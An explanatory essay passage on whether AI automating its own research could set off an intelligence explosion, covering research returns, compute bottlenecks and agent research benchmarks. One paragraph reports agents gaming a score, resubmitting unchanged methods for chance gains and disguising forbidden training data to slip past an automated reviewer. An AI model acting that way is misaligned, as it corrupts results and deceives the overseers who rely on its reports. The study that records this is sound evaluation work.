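This affects Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. With r at 1, they calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. But if r were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the survey is weak evidence that the loop has passed the threshold, but their conclusion still depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

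### Research that the counts leave out

The measures of effort are no more reliable. For language models, researchers can count published papers on language processing, which gives a central estimate of r above 1, again with great uncertainty. But this count misses research in other fields that contributed to language models. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's models, uses residual connections, which are shortcuts that let information skip layers of the network. They came largely from work on image recognition. Adding every paper on image recognition would not solve the problem, because most are unrelated to language models.

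Counting the staff and chips of AI companies has a similar flaw. OpenAI's researchers build on ideas from universities, whose work doesn't appear in the company's records. University research has probably grown more slowly than research inside AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of total effort and raise r. It's unclear how much of it to include, because a method that works on a university's small computers may fail in a company's largest training runs.

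Data could bias the estimates the other way. If a model improves because its developers bought better text or paid experts to write examples, the gain looks like algorithmic progress, but AI systems doing research might be unable to repeat it without new data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. They suggest that filtering out poor training text brings a gain only once. AI might be able to produce other kinds of data itself, such as practice tasks that a computer can mark. The effect on r therefore depends on which kind of data brought the past gains, which AI companies rarely disclose.

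On the output side, researchers usually have only an average growth rate for language models over many years, so they assume that progress was constant. Reasoning models may have sped up progress recently, in which case the average would understate the current pace.

### The correction for compute

Research at AI companies uses enormous amounts of computing power, which a count of researchers or papers leaves out. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model algorithms became roughly three times as efficient each year. Compute probably makes up about two-thirds of an AI company's research spending. If the company divides its budget well, compute's contribution to research matches its share of spending, so a 1% increase in compute raises total research input by about 0.67%, and a 1% increase in labour raises it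 by about 0.33%.

With these weights, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives an r just below 1, which is the return when labour and compute grow together. In a software-only explosion, AI adds labour while the stock of chips stays the same, so only a third of the research input grows. The effective return falls to a third of r, or about 0.32.

The same correction would lower the estimate for image recognition from 1.4 to less than 0.5, and even the top of its range from 2.4 to 0.8. Forethought only halved its estimates to allow for fixed computing power. The size of the correction depends on compute's share of research spending, which is a guess. If the share is 59%, r falls by a factor of about 2.4, and if it is 75%, by a factor of 4. The reasoning also assumes that companies know what an extra chip or researcher is worth, because any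 misjudgment would affect their budgets.

The correction leaves out one effect that favours acceleration. Better algorithms can make AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous. By Davidson and Houlden's estimate, a doubling of efficiency is worth four times as many copies, or two doublings of the workforce, which would double the effective return. The next table applies both changes to three of the estimates of yearly progress, with research input growing 3.2-fold a year and compute making up two-thirds of spending:

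| Yearly algorithmic progress | r from past growth | Effective return with compute fixed | Effective return if AI also gets cleverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 6-fold | 1.56 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| 10-fold | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

With compute fixed, extra copies alone would not sustain an acceleration under any of the three estimates. If better algorithms also make AI cleverer by as much as Davidson and Houlden suppose, tenfold progress would sustain one, threefold would not, and sixfold would be almost exactly at the threshold. Anyone confident that r is above or below 1 must therefore be relying on something other than past growth rates, such as a view of how much cleverness helps.

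### When the number of researchers jumps

Even perfect measurements of past growth would not settle what happens when AI takes over research. In Jones's equation, r is λ divided by β, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up the work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort and results both grow steadily, we can estimate r from the historical record, but not λ or β separately. In the US economy, effort and productivity rose so closely together that, by Erdil and colleagues' calculation, 67 years of observations are only about as useful as three for separating λ from β.

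We therefore can't tell from a record of steady growth how much a field's progress would speed up at first if AI automated its research. Suppose λ and β are both 1 in one field and both 0.2 in another. Then r is 1 in both, and steady growth in effort has produced equally fast progress in each. If AI suddenly multiplies the number of researchers by 30, progress initially becomes 30 times as fast in the first field but only about twice as fast in the second.

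Jones wrote his equation for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. AI could multiply that number by thousands within a few years, far outside the range in which the equation has been tested. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, so with enough of them it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones.

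The researchers in all these records were human. They differed in training and experience, and they used better computers every few years. Adding copies of one AI might help more or less than adding people did. Historical records can't show which, because no field has yet replaced its human researchers with machines.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that their ratio would become unreliable once AI pushed progress off its steady path. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the results. Such trials could directly measure the effect of extra researchers. They would be expensive, but companies could reduce the cost by adding AI labour instead of people.

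## Evidence on whether computing power, data or time holds research back

The correction for compute in the historical estimates of r assumes that thinking can partly replace chips. How well it can replace them matters far more when AI multiplies the amount of thinking a thousandfold. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 experiments at a time. AI then gives it the equivalent of a million researchers, but no extra chips for experiments. If every discovery takes one researcher and one experiment, research goes no faster than before, because only 1,000 researchers can run experiments at a time. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. If careful reasoning can replace many experiments, the two inputs are substitutes, and the extra researchers help a great deal.

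The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Below 1, the fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on the pace of research, however many researchers the company adds. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates such ceilings with a standard formula that gives labour and compute equal weight at the start. The table uses the same formula and leaves out duplicated work and the rising difficulty of ideas:

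| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times as many researchers | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times | no ceiling |
| 1 | 32 times | no ceiling |
| 0.91 | 18 times | about 1,000 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | about 6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

Estimates of the elasticity for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one for US manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were like manufacturing, a million researchers would speed it up about fivefold, and a billion would hardly do better. The maximum speedup also depends on the starting weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending at AI companies, the maximum for an elasticity of 0.83 drops from 32-fold to less than eightfold.

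### Two readings of the same company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself from how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that wants to keep its costs down will shift towards compute, and it will shift further if compute can easily replace people. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of compute from chip rental prices.

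They analysed the data in two ways. The first counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so when the relative price of compute halves, a company uses about six times as much of it per researcher. The second counts how many experiments near the size of a full training run a company can carry out, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the margin of error easily includes zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

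The same history can produce both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a company ends up using 400 times as much of it per researcher. That gives an elasticity of 2.6. Suppose also that a full training run now uses 1,000 times as much compute as before. An experiment the size of a full run then costs 100 times as much relative to a researcher, yet the company runs only 60% fewer of them per researcher. That gives an elasticity of 0.2, which suggests that its researchers could do little without these experiments.

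The choice between the two versions matters because, if compute is fixed and the elasticity is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, the progress of a fixed team of humans would also have accelerated, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. If raw compute were what mattered, taking the size of training runs into account should have left the estimate unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero, which counts against the first version. The second version rests on worse data, because companies don't publish their yearly research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments at each company constant. Even the first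 version is less secure than its margin of error suggests. With another way of calculating the price of compute, its estimate drops to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, but not clearly so.

### Where research compute goes

Better figures exist for single years. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's documents for investors that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It then estimated the cost of training each model that OpenAI released or announced around that time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the cost of these final training runs at 9.6% of that total. The figure was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that had published their spending before going public.

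The other 90% at OpenAI paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released, though people often describe it all as spending on experiments. The figure is a share of spending, not of calculations performed, and chips stand idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or restart failed runs.

Even so, the estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. If they were off by the same factor every year, their elasticities would not be affected, but if the ratio has changed since 2014, both elasticities could be wrong.

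Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies find them valuable, but AI researchers might still manage with fewer. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share isn't public and may have been tiny, but the company evidently judged that more AI labour was a good use of the chips.

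### Algorithms that need large training runs

Even when researchers can run plenty of experiments, a fixed stock of chips could slow progress if better algorithms help only in ever larger training runs. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to identify the inventions that produced this gain.

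Researchers began with a small transformer and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same score. Most of the modern components cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the move to the transformer from the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, they cut it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the gains partly overlap.

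Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest score and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The gains from later refinements to the transformer did not grow with scale, since early and modern transformers improved at almost the same rate as they got bigger.

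Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, and the switch to the Chinchilla rule for another 3.7-fold. Together they make up 88% of the total, counted in doublings. With a very small budget, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

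If nobody had invented anything after 2023 but companies had kept buying chips, the transformer's efficiency lead over the LSTM would still have widened every year. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, efficiency measured against the LSTM keeps rising by about 63% a year, while efficiency measured against an ordinary transformer doesn't rise at all. Some of the algorithmic progress in the historical records is therefore a by-product of growing compute and would end if training compute stopped growing. An r calculated from those records would be too high for a takeoff driven by software alone.

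A company with a fixed stock of chips could still make progress. If its stock is large, a new design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM would bring an immediate gain of several hundredfold. Progress would depend on rare inventions like this, with long waits between them. A million AI researchers might shorten the waits, but nobody has data on how common such inventions are.

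Past methods may also have relied on large training runs only because companies kept buying chips, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods. One reason to doubt they would find them is that university researchers have worked with small budgets all along, and small-scale progress was still slow. But universities had far less money and staff than the companies, so their record is a poor guide to what a million automated researchers might find.

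The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, so the 352-fold figure depends on extending a trend far beyond the sizes tested. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues didn't cover methods introduced after 2023, including most of the training that teaches models to reason.

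### Ways around a shortage of chips

Researchers can run smaller experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI had already chosen the method it was making forecasts for, and choosing between methods is harder. A design that does worse at small scale but better at large scale would fail every small test. The transformer would have passed, because it beat the LSTM even in the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Researchers relying on small experiments would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated its value.

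Researchers can also choose experiments more carefully. A company with a million researchers could check every program for bugs before running it, compare each result with everything already known, and stop a run as soon as the answer was clear. The gain could be large, but it would mostly come only once. If nine out of ten experiments now produce nothing useful, perfect selection would make the chips ten times as productive, but there would then be no more waste to remove.

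Better algorithms, however, keep reducing the computing power that experiments need. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Davidson thinks this removes the basis of the objection, because the number of experiments grows along with the number of researchers. His argument works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on something close to the company's best model, greater efficiency improves that model but doesn't increase the number of tests.

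Forethought questions the need for near-frontier experiments, noting that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run far fewer of these experiments at the end of the past decade than at the beginning, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend strictly on the number of such experiments, but weaker evidence about a single leading company, whose share of the world's chips may have grown.

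Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply. They usually come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. Studies of longer periods find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful, and automated researchers might do that within weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

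Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of compute would have little effect early in an intelligence explosion but might stop it later. But even early on, the exact value matters. With 1,000 times as many researchers, research would go 32 times as fast if the elasticity is 1, but only 10 times as fast if it is 0.83. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

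### Data

For the first stage of training, up to 2023, the available measurements don't support Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of collections of web text, in which most older collections were within a factor of three in training efficiency, though the creators of the best new collection claimed a tenfold gain. Counted in doublings, a threefold gain is about a tenth of the 22,000-fold total efficiency gain, and a tenfold gain is less than a quarter. Data may have mattered more since then, and it's hard to compare collections fairly because a model's score depends partly on which text researchers test it on.

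Millidge's claim is more plausible for the later stages of training, for which companies buy specially made examples and practice tasks. But companies publish too little about this for outsiders to check the claim.

A shortage of data would also make a narrow acceleration more likely, because AI can write and mark its own programming exercises but can't produce the results of a drug trial.

### How long training runs take

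The generation time can't be shorter than the time a developer needs to train a new model, unless the improvement needs no new training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run took between 90 and 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips. Frontier runs have been getting longer by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish first. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027, and training compute would then grow more slowly unless companies added chips faster.

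The same reasoning implies that training runs would get shorter in a takeoff. In the simplest calculation, chips and methods improve at a steady percentage rate, and each run can use only what was available when it started. The best length for a run is then inversely proportional to the rate of improvement. If nine months is best today, a tenfold increase in that rate would reduce the best length to about 27 days. A company would still lose compute, since a run one-tenth as long on the same chips uses one-tenth as much.

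Efficiency gains can make up for the time lost to training. Forethought gives the example of a company with a two-month training run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. The company could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. This suggests that training time would slow progress rather than stop it.

### Paying for more chips

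A company that earns enough from AI can buy the computing power it lacks, but until recently investors paid for much of the growth. Epoch AI cites projections that Anthropic would spend about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training, and take in $4.5 billion in revenue. By the end of July 2026, its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Spending can't triple every year for long. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and three more triplings would take it to about $27 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. Cheaper chips would let companies buy more computing power with the same money, but a lack of electricity or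 local opposition to data centres could stop the growth sooner. Reinvested revenue could therefore speed up AI progress for a few years, but this could last longer only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

### Experiments that AI companies could run

Past spending is a poor guide to the elasticity of substitution, because companies chose their own mix of researchers and chips while other conditions were also changing. The randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose would avoid this problem. For instance, a company could give some teams twice the experimental compute, others twice the AI labour, others both, and the rest neither. It would have to limit how much the teams learned from one another, because otherwise a discovery by one team would raise the results of all of them.

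A survey of research managers would be even cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The elasticity can be calculated from the three answers. Suppose a manager expects 20% more progress from doubling the researchers and 50% more from doubling the compute. If the elasticity is 1, the two gains multiply, and doubling both should bring 80% more. If the manager expects well over 80%, researchers and compute are complements, and if the manager expects well under 80%, they are substitutes.

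Managers would have to guess, but they have already seen similar changes, since staff and chips at the leading companies have more than doubled in some years. Neither their guesses nor a trial can directly test a thousandfold increase in researchers. A trial lasting a few months would also miss any later gains from reorganising research around plentiful AI labour, so it might overstate the shortage of chips. Repeating the trial every year, with more AI labour each time, would show whether the benefit of adding researchers was starting to level off.

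## Controlled tests of AI doing research

Several groups have directly tested how much research AI could take over, which historical records can't show because they describe research by people. They gave research tasks to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through many steps on their own, and compared the results with what people had achieved.

### Tasks with a clear score

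The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026), a research group that tests how well AI works on its own, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, as the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The model has only 124 million parameters, but developers of far larger models have adopted Muon, a training method invented in the contest.

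METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) compares how much progress people and agents make in this contest on the same budget. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two make equal progress. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and people make more on larger ones.

To estimate the cost of human effort, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who remembered spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. Together with estimates based on the code of other records, this suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% saved, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The real cost may be higher, because METR didn't count the time people spent thinking and talking about ideas between records.

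METR then let six AI models try to beat a record from March 2026, each spending up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1.5%, roughly as much as people do with one or two new records. The contest's maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain, but rejected others as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target.

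These horizons depend heavily on the price of human effort. If people need $10,000 for each 1%, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if they need $1,000, it falls to $120. METR also thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The study compares people to agents working alone, so it can't show what people could do with an agent's help.

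The study's results for people bear on two other unknowns. As the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, each 1% improvement seems to have taken people about the same effort. In Jones's equation, this would put β close to zero, meaning that ideas were hardly getting harder to find, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The two contributors also spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing power for all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. A shortage of chips evidently did little to slow people down at this small scale.

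Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger gains on a similar task. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

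The gap between the 52-fold and 1.5% gains comes mostly from the agents' starting code. People had already made the NanoGPT code about 30 times as fast, while Anthropic's code still had a lot to fix. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends on the starting code and doesn't carry over to real training runs. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold is better evidence, because the test stayed the same. But Anthropic doesn't say how much a person would gain in a week or a month, so we can't tell from its test whether people would eventually catch up.

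### Freedom to choose the method

Agents have also done well when people fixed the question and the score but left the method open. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

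The agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as the two people, though at a price most laboratories could afford. The agents designed every experiment themselves. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells, so some of the 97% may be specific to that test.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried the same approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and shared the result. The score combined three to five public tests so that a method earned nothing unless it improved all of them.

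The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

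Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people submitted an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing the result. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. The hidden test and the larger models guard against this, so luck doesn't explain the whole result.

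In a second comparison, 30 groups of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, which suggests that people had little to add once the question and the scoring were set. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model it helped train scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The weaker AI did useful work on the stronger one, though only on the ten failures that the audit measured.

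Working towards a score also gives agents an incentive to cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it disguised forbidden training data to get it past an automated reviewer.

### Low-hanging improvements

Agents often beat people on a small budget and fall behind on a large one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by treating possible improvements as apples on a tree. A robot picks faster and more cheaply than a person but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is:

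s × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − s) × e^(−hH)

Here s is the share of improvements that AI can find at all. H and A are the amounts spent on human and AI effort, and h and a are the rates at which each finds the remaining improvements. The first term covers improvements that both people and AI can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, of which AI can find 30. For each $1,000 spent, AI finds half of what remains within its reach, while people find 5% of everything that remains. The first $1,000 buys 15 improvements from AI or 5 from people. After about $7,000, either would have found about 30, so $7,000 is the AI's expenditure horizon. Another $7,000 would buy almost nothing more from AI but about 21 more improvements from people. An agent can therefore be worth as much as a person for a while, even though adding a second agent would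 help less than adding a second person.

In most growth models, better AI permanently speeds up research, but in this one each new AI model brings only a single jump. Progress then returns to the human pace until an AI model with a longer reach comes out. If companies release models every few months, the jumps may look like steady progress. The feedback loop can still sustain itself if each generation's improvements extend the next generation's reach by more than its own reach had grown. Whether this happens depends on how many easy improvements are left, which nobody knows.

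Cunningham and Shetty estimate the reach of AI in March 2026 only loosely, as about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. Their model also leaves out experimental compute and the help that AI gives to human researchers.

METR's NanoGPT runs fit the model fairly well. The weakest agents found little or nothing and stopped making progress. The newer ones gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, so their returns diminished, but they were still making progress when the budget ran out. In another example that Cunningham and Shetty cite, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on similar training code for two days. It tried about 700 changes, and the 20 or so that helped cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's standard by about 11%. Most of the useful changes adjusted settings.

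The contest's own history is less clear. Four of the first 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rates all four as shallow or moderate ideas. Many recent human records were no deeper, so four cases are too few to show a difference between AI and human ideas. One of the agents found that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had overlooked for months.

Shallow ideas can add up to a large improvement. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate changes made training about 21 times as fast, and deeper ideas multiplied that by only about 1.5. But some of the shallow changes consisted of adopting a sophisticated tool that people had built elsewhere. Without those tools, there would have been fewer shallow improvements available.

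The agents' wins in the Anthropic and Chen tests also fit the model, since people had spent only a week or a day on those exact tasks and many easy improvements probably remained. But the wins support the model only weakly, because people didn't have enough time to show whether they would overtake the agents.

Mathematics offers a test on problems from a collection that both people and AI have already worked on. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and AI systems have recently solved some of them. Quanta Magazine reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to three more, which GPT-6 Astra had found before its release. Announcements like this leave out the failed attempts and usually the cost. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore tested five AI systems under the same limits on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. According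 to Epoch AI, each system had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two of the 68 problems. Any score above zero is remarkable, because no person had solved these problems. The same model had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers. By late October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, so a low score on a $300 budget doesn't mean the rest are out of reach.

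The low score also shows that a problem can be hard for AI even when solutions are easy to check. In the NanoGPT contest, an agent can see after every experiment whether it is getting closer. A proof checker only accepts or rejects a complete proof, and gives little sign of whether a failed approach was promising. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Cunningham and Shetty, compares AI tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air. He says they either clear the low walls or fail, and are bad at finding halfway points from which somebody else could climb on.

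### Research without a score

In most research, somebody has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this by giving them the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so they could not look up the findings. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives is no longer the kind it can handle.

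Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own thinking, and chips for experiments. The authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They praised its survey of earlier research and said its first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. It also did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

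It failed at deciding what to do with its results. On the question about personas, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours on thin evidence, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It had to consult AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. In response, it added caveats and narrowed its claims but didn't try another approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain the failures.

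Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it. The model used more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the team are known for arguing that runaway superintelligence is unlikely to come soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team has published its reviews and records so that others can check the verdicts, and it plans to test newer models.

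Blind peer review avoids the graders' bias but is unreliable in other ways. A system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough to be accepted. But when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same set of its own submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were run again. An AI developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

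Anthropic tested judgement on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

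Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, which made the researcher easy to beat. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. It suggests that newer models are better than older ones at choosing the next step, provided one copy of Claude is a fair judge of another.

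So AI does best when it can measure each attempt quickly and cheaply, and does less well when it has to choose a question or decide whether a result answers it. This pattern has exceptions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. It also cites a study in which AI sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would work.

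These tests give the most direct evidence on which research tasks people still have to do and how quickly that share is shrinking. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even if people always keep some tasks, as long as their share falls fast enough. Chan and colleagues say we lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress. If judgement stays hard to automate, any acceleration could be narrow.

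AI may also produce results faster than anyone can judge them. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some of the research needed to make AI safe is so hard to supervise that people and agents could both miss the same systematic errors, and the flawed work would look convincing. The agent in the Kirgis test argued from a few failed attempts that no detector could exist, but experts who had spent months on the question recognized the mistake immediately. Such a mistake would be much harder to catch on a question that nobody had already spent months studying.

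### People working with AI

Most researchers use AI as an assistant, so its effect on their own output also matters. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers did some of their tasks with AI and others without it. They were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's research, but they believed that AI had made them faster. AI coding tools have since improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies, but the developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

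In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of their gain from AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. To make such an estimate, people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and they may remember the hours of typing AI saved better than the hours they spent checking its output. They may also judge by the part of the job that changed most. If a researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on programming and AI makes it ten times as fast, the same week's work takes 31 hours, so the researcher is only about 1.3 times as productive overall.

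People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. An analyst who used to make one chart a day and now makes four can truthfully report four times the output, even if nobody needed the extra three.

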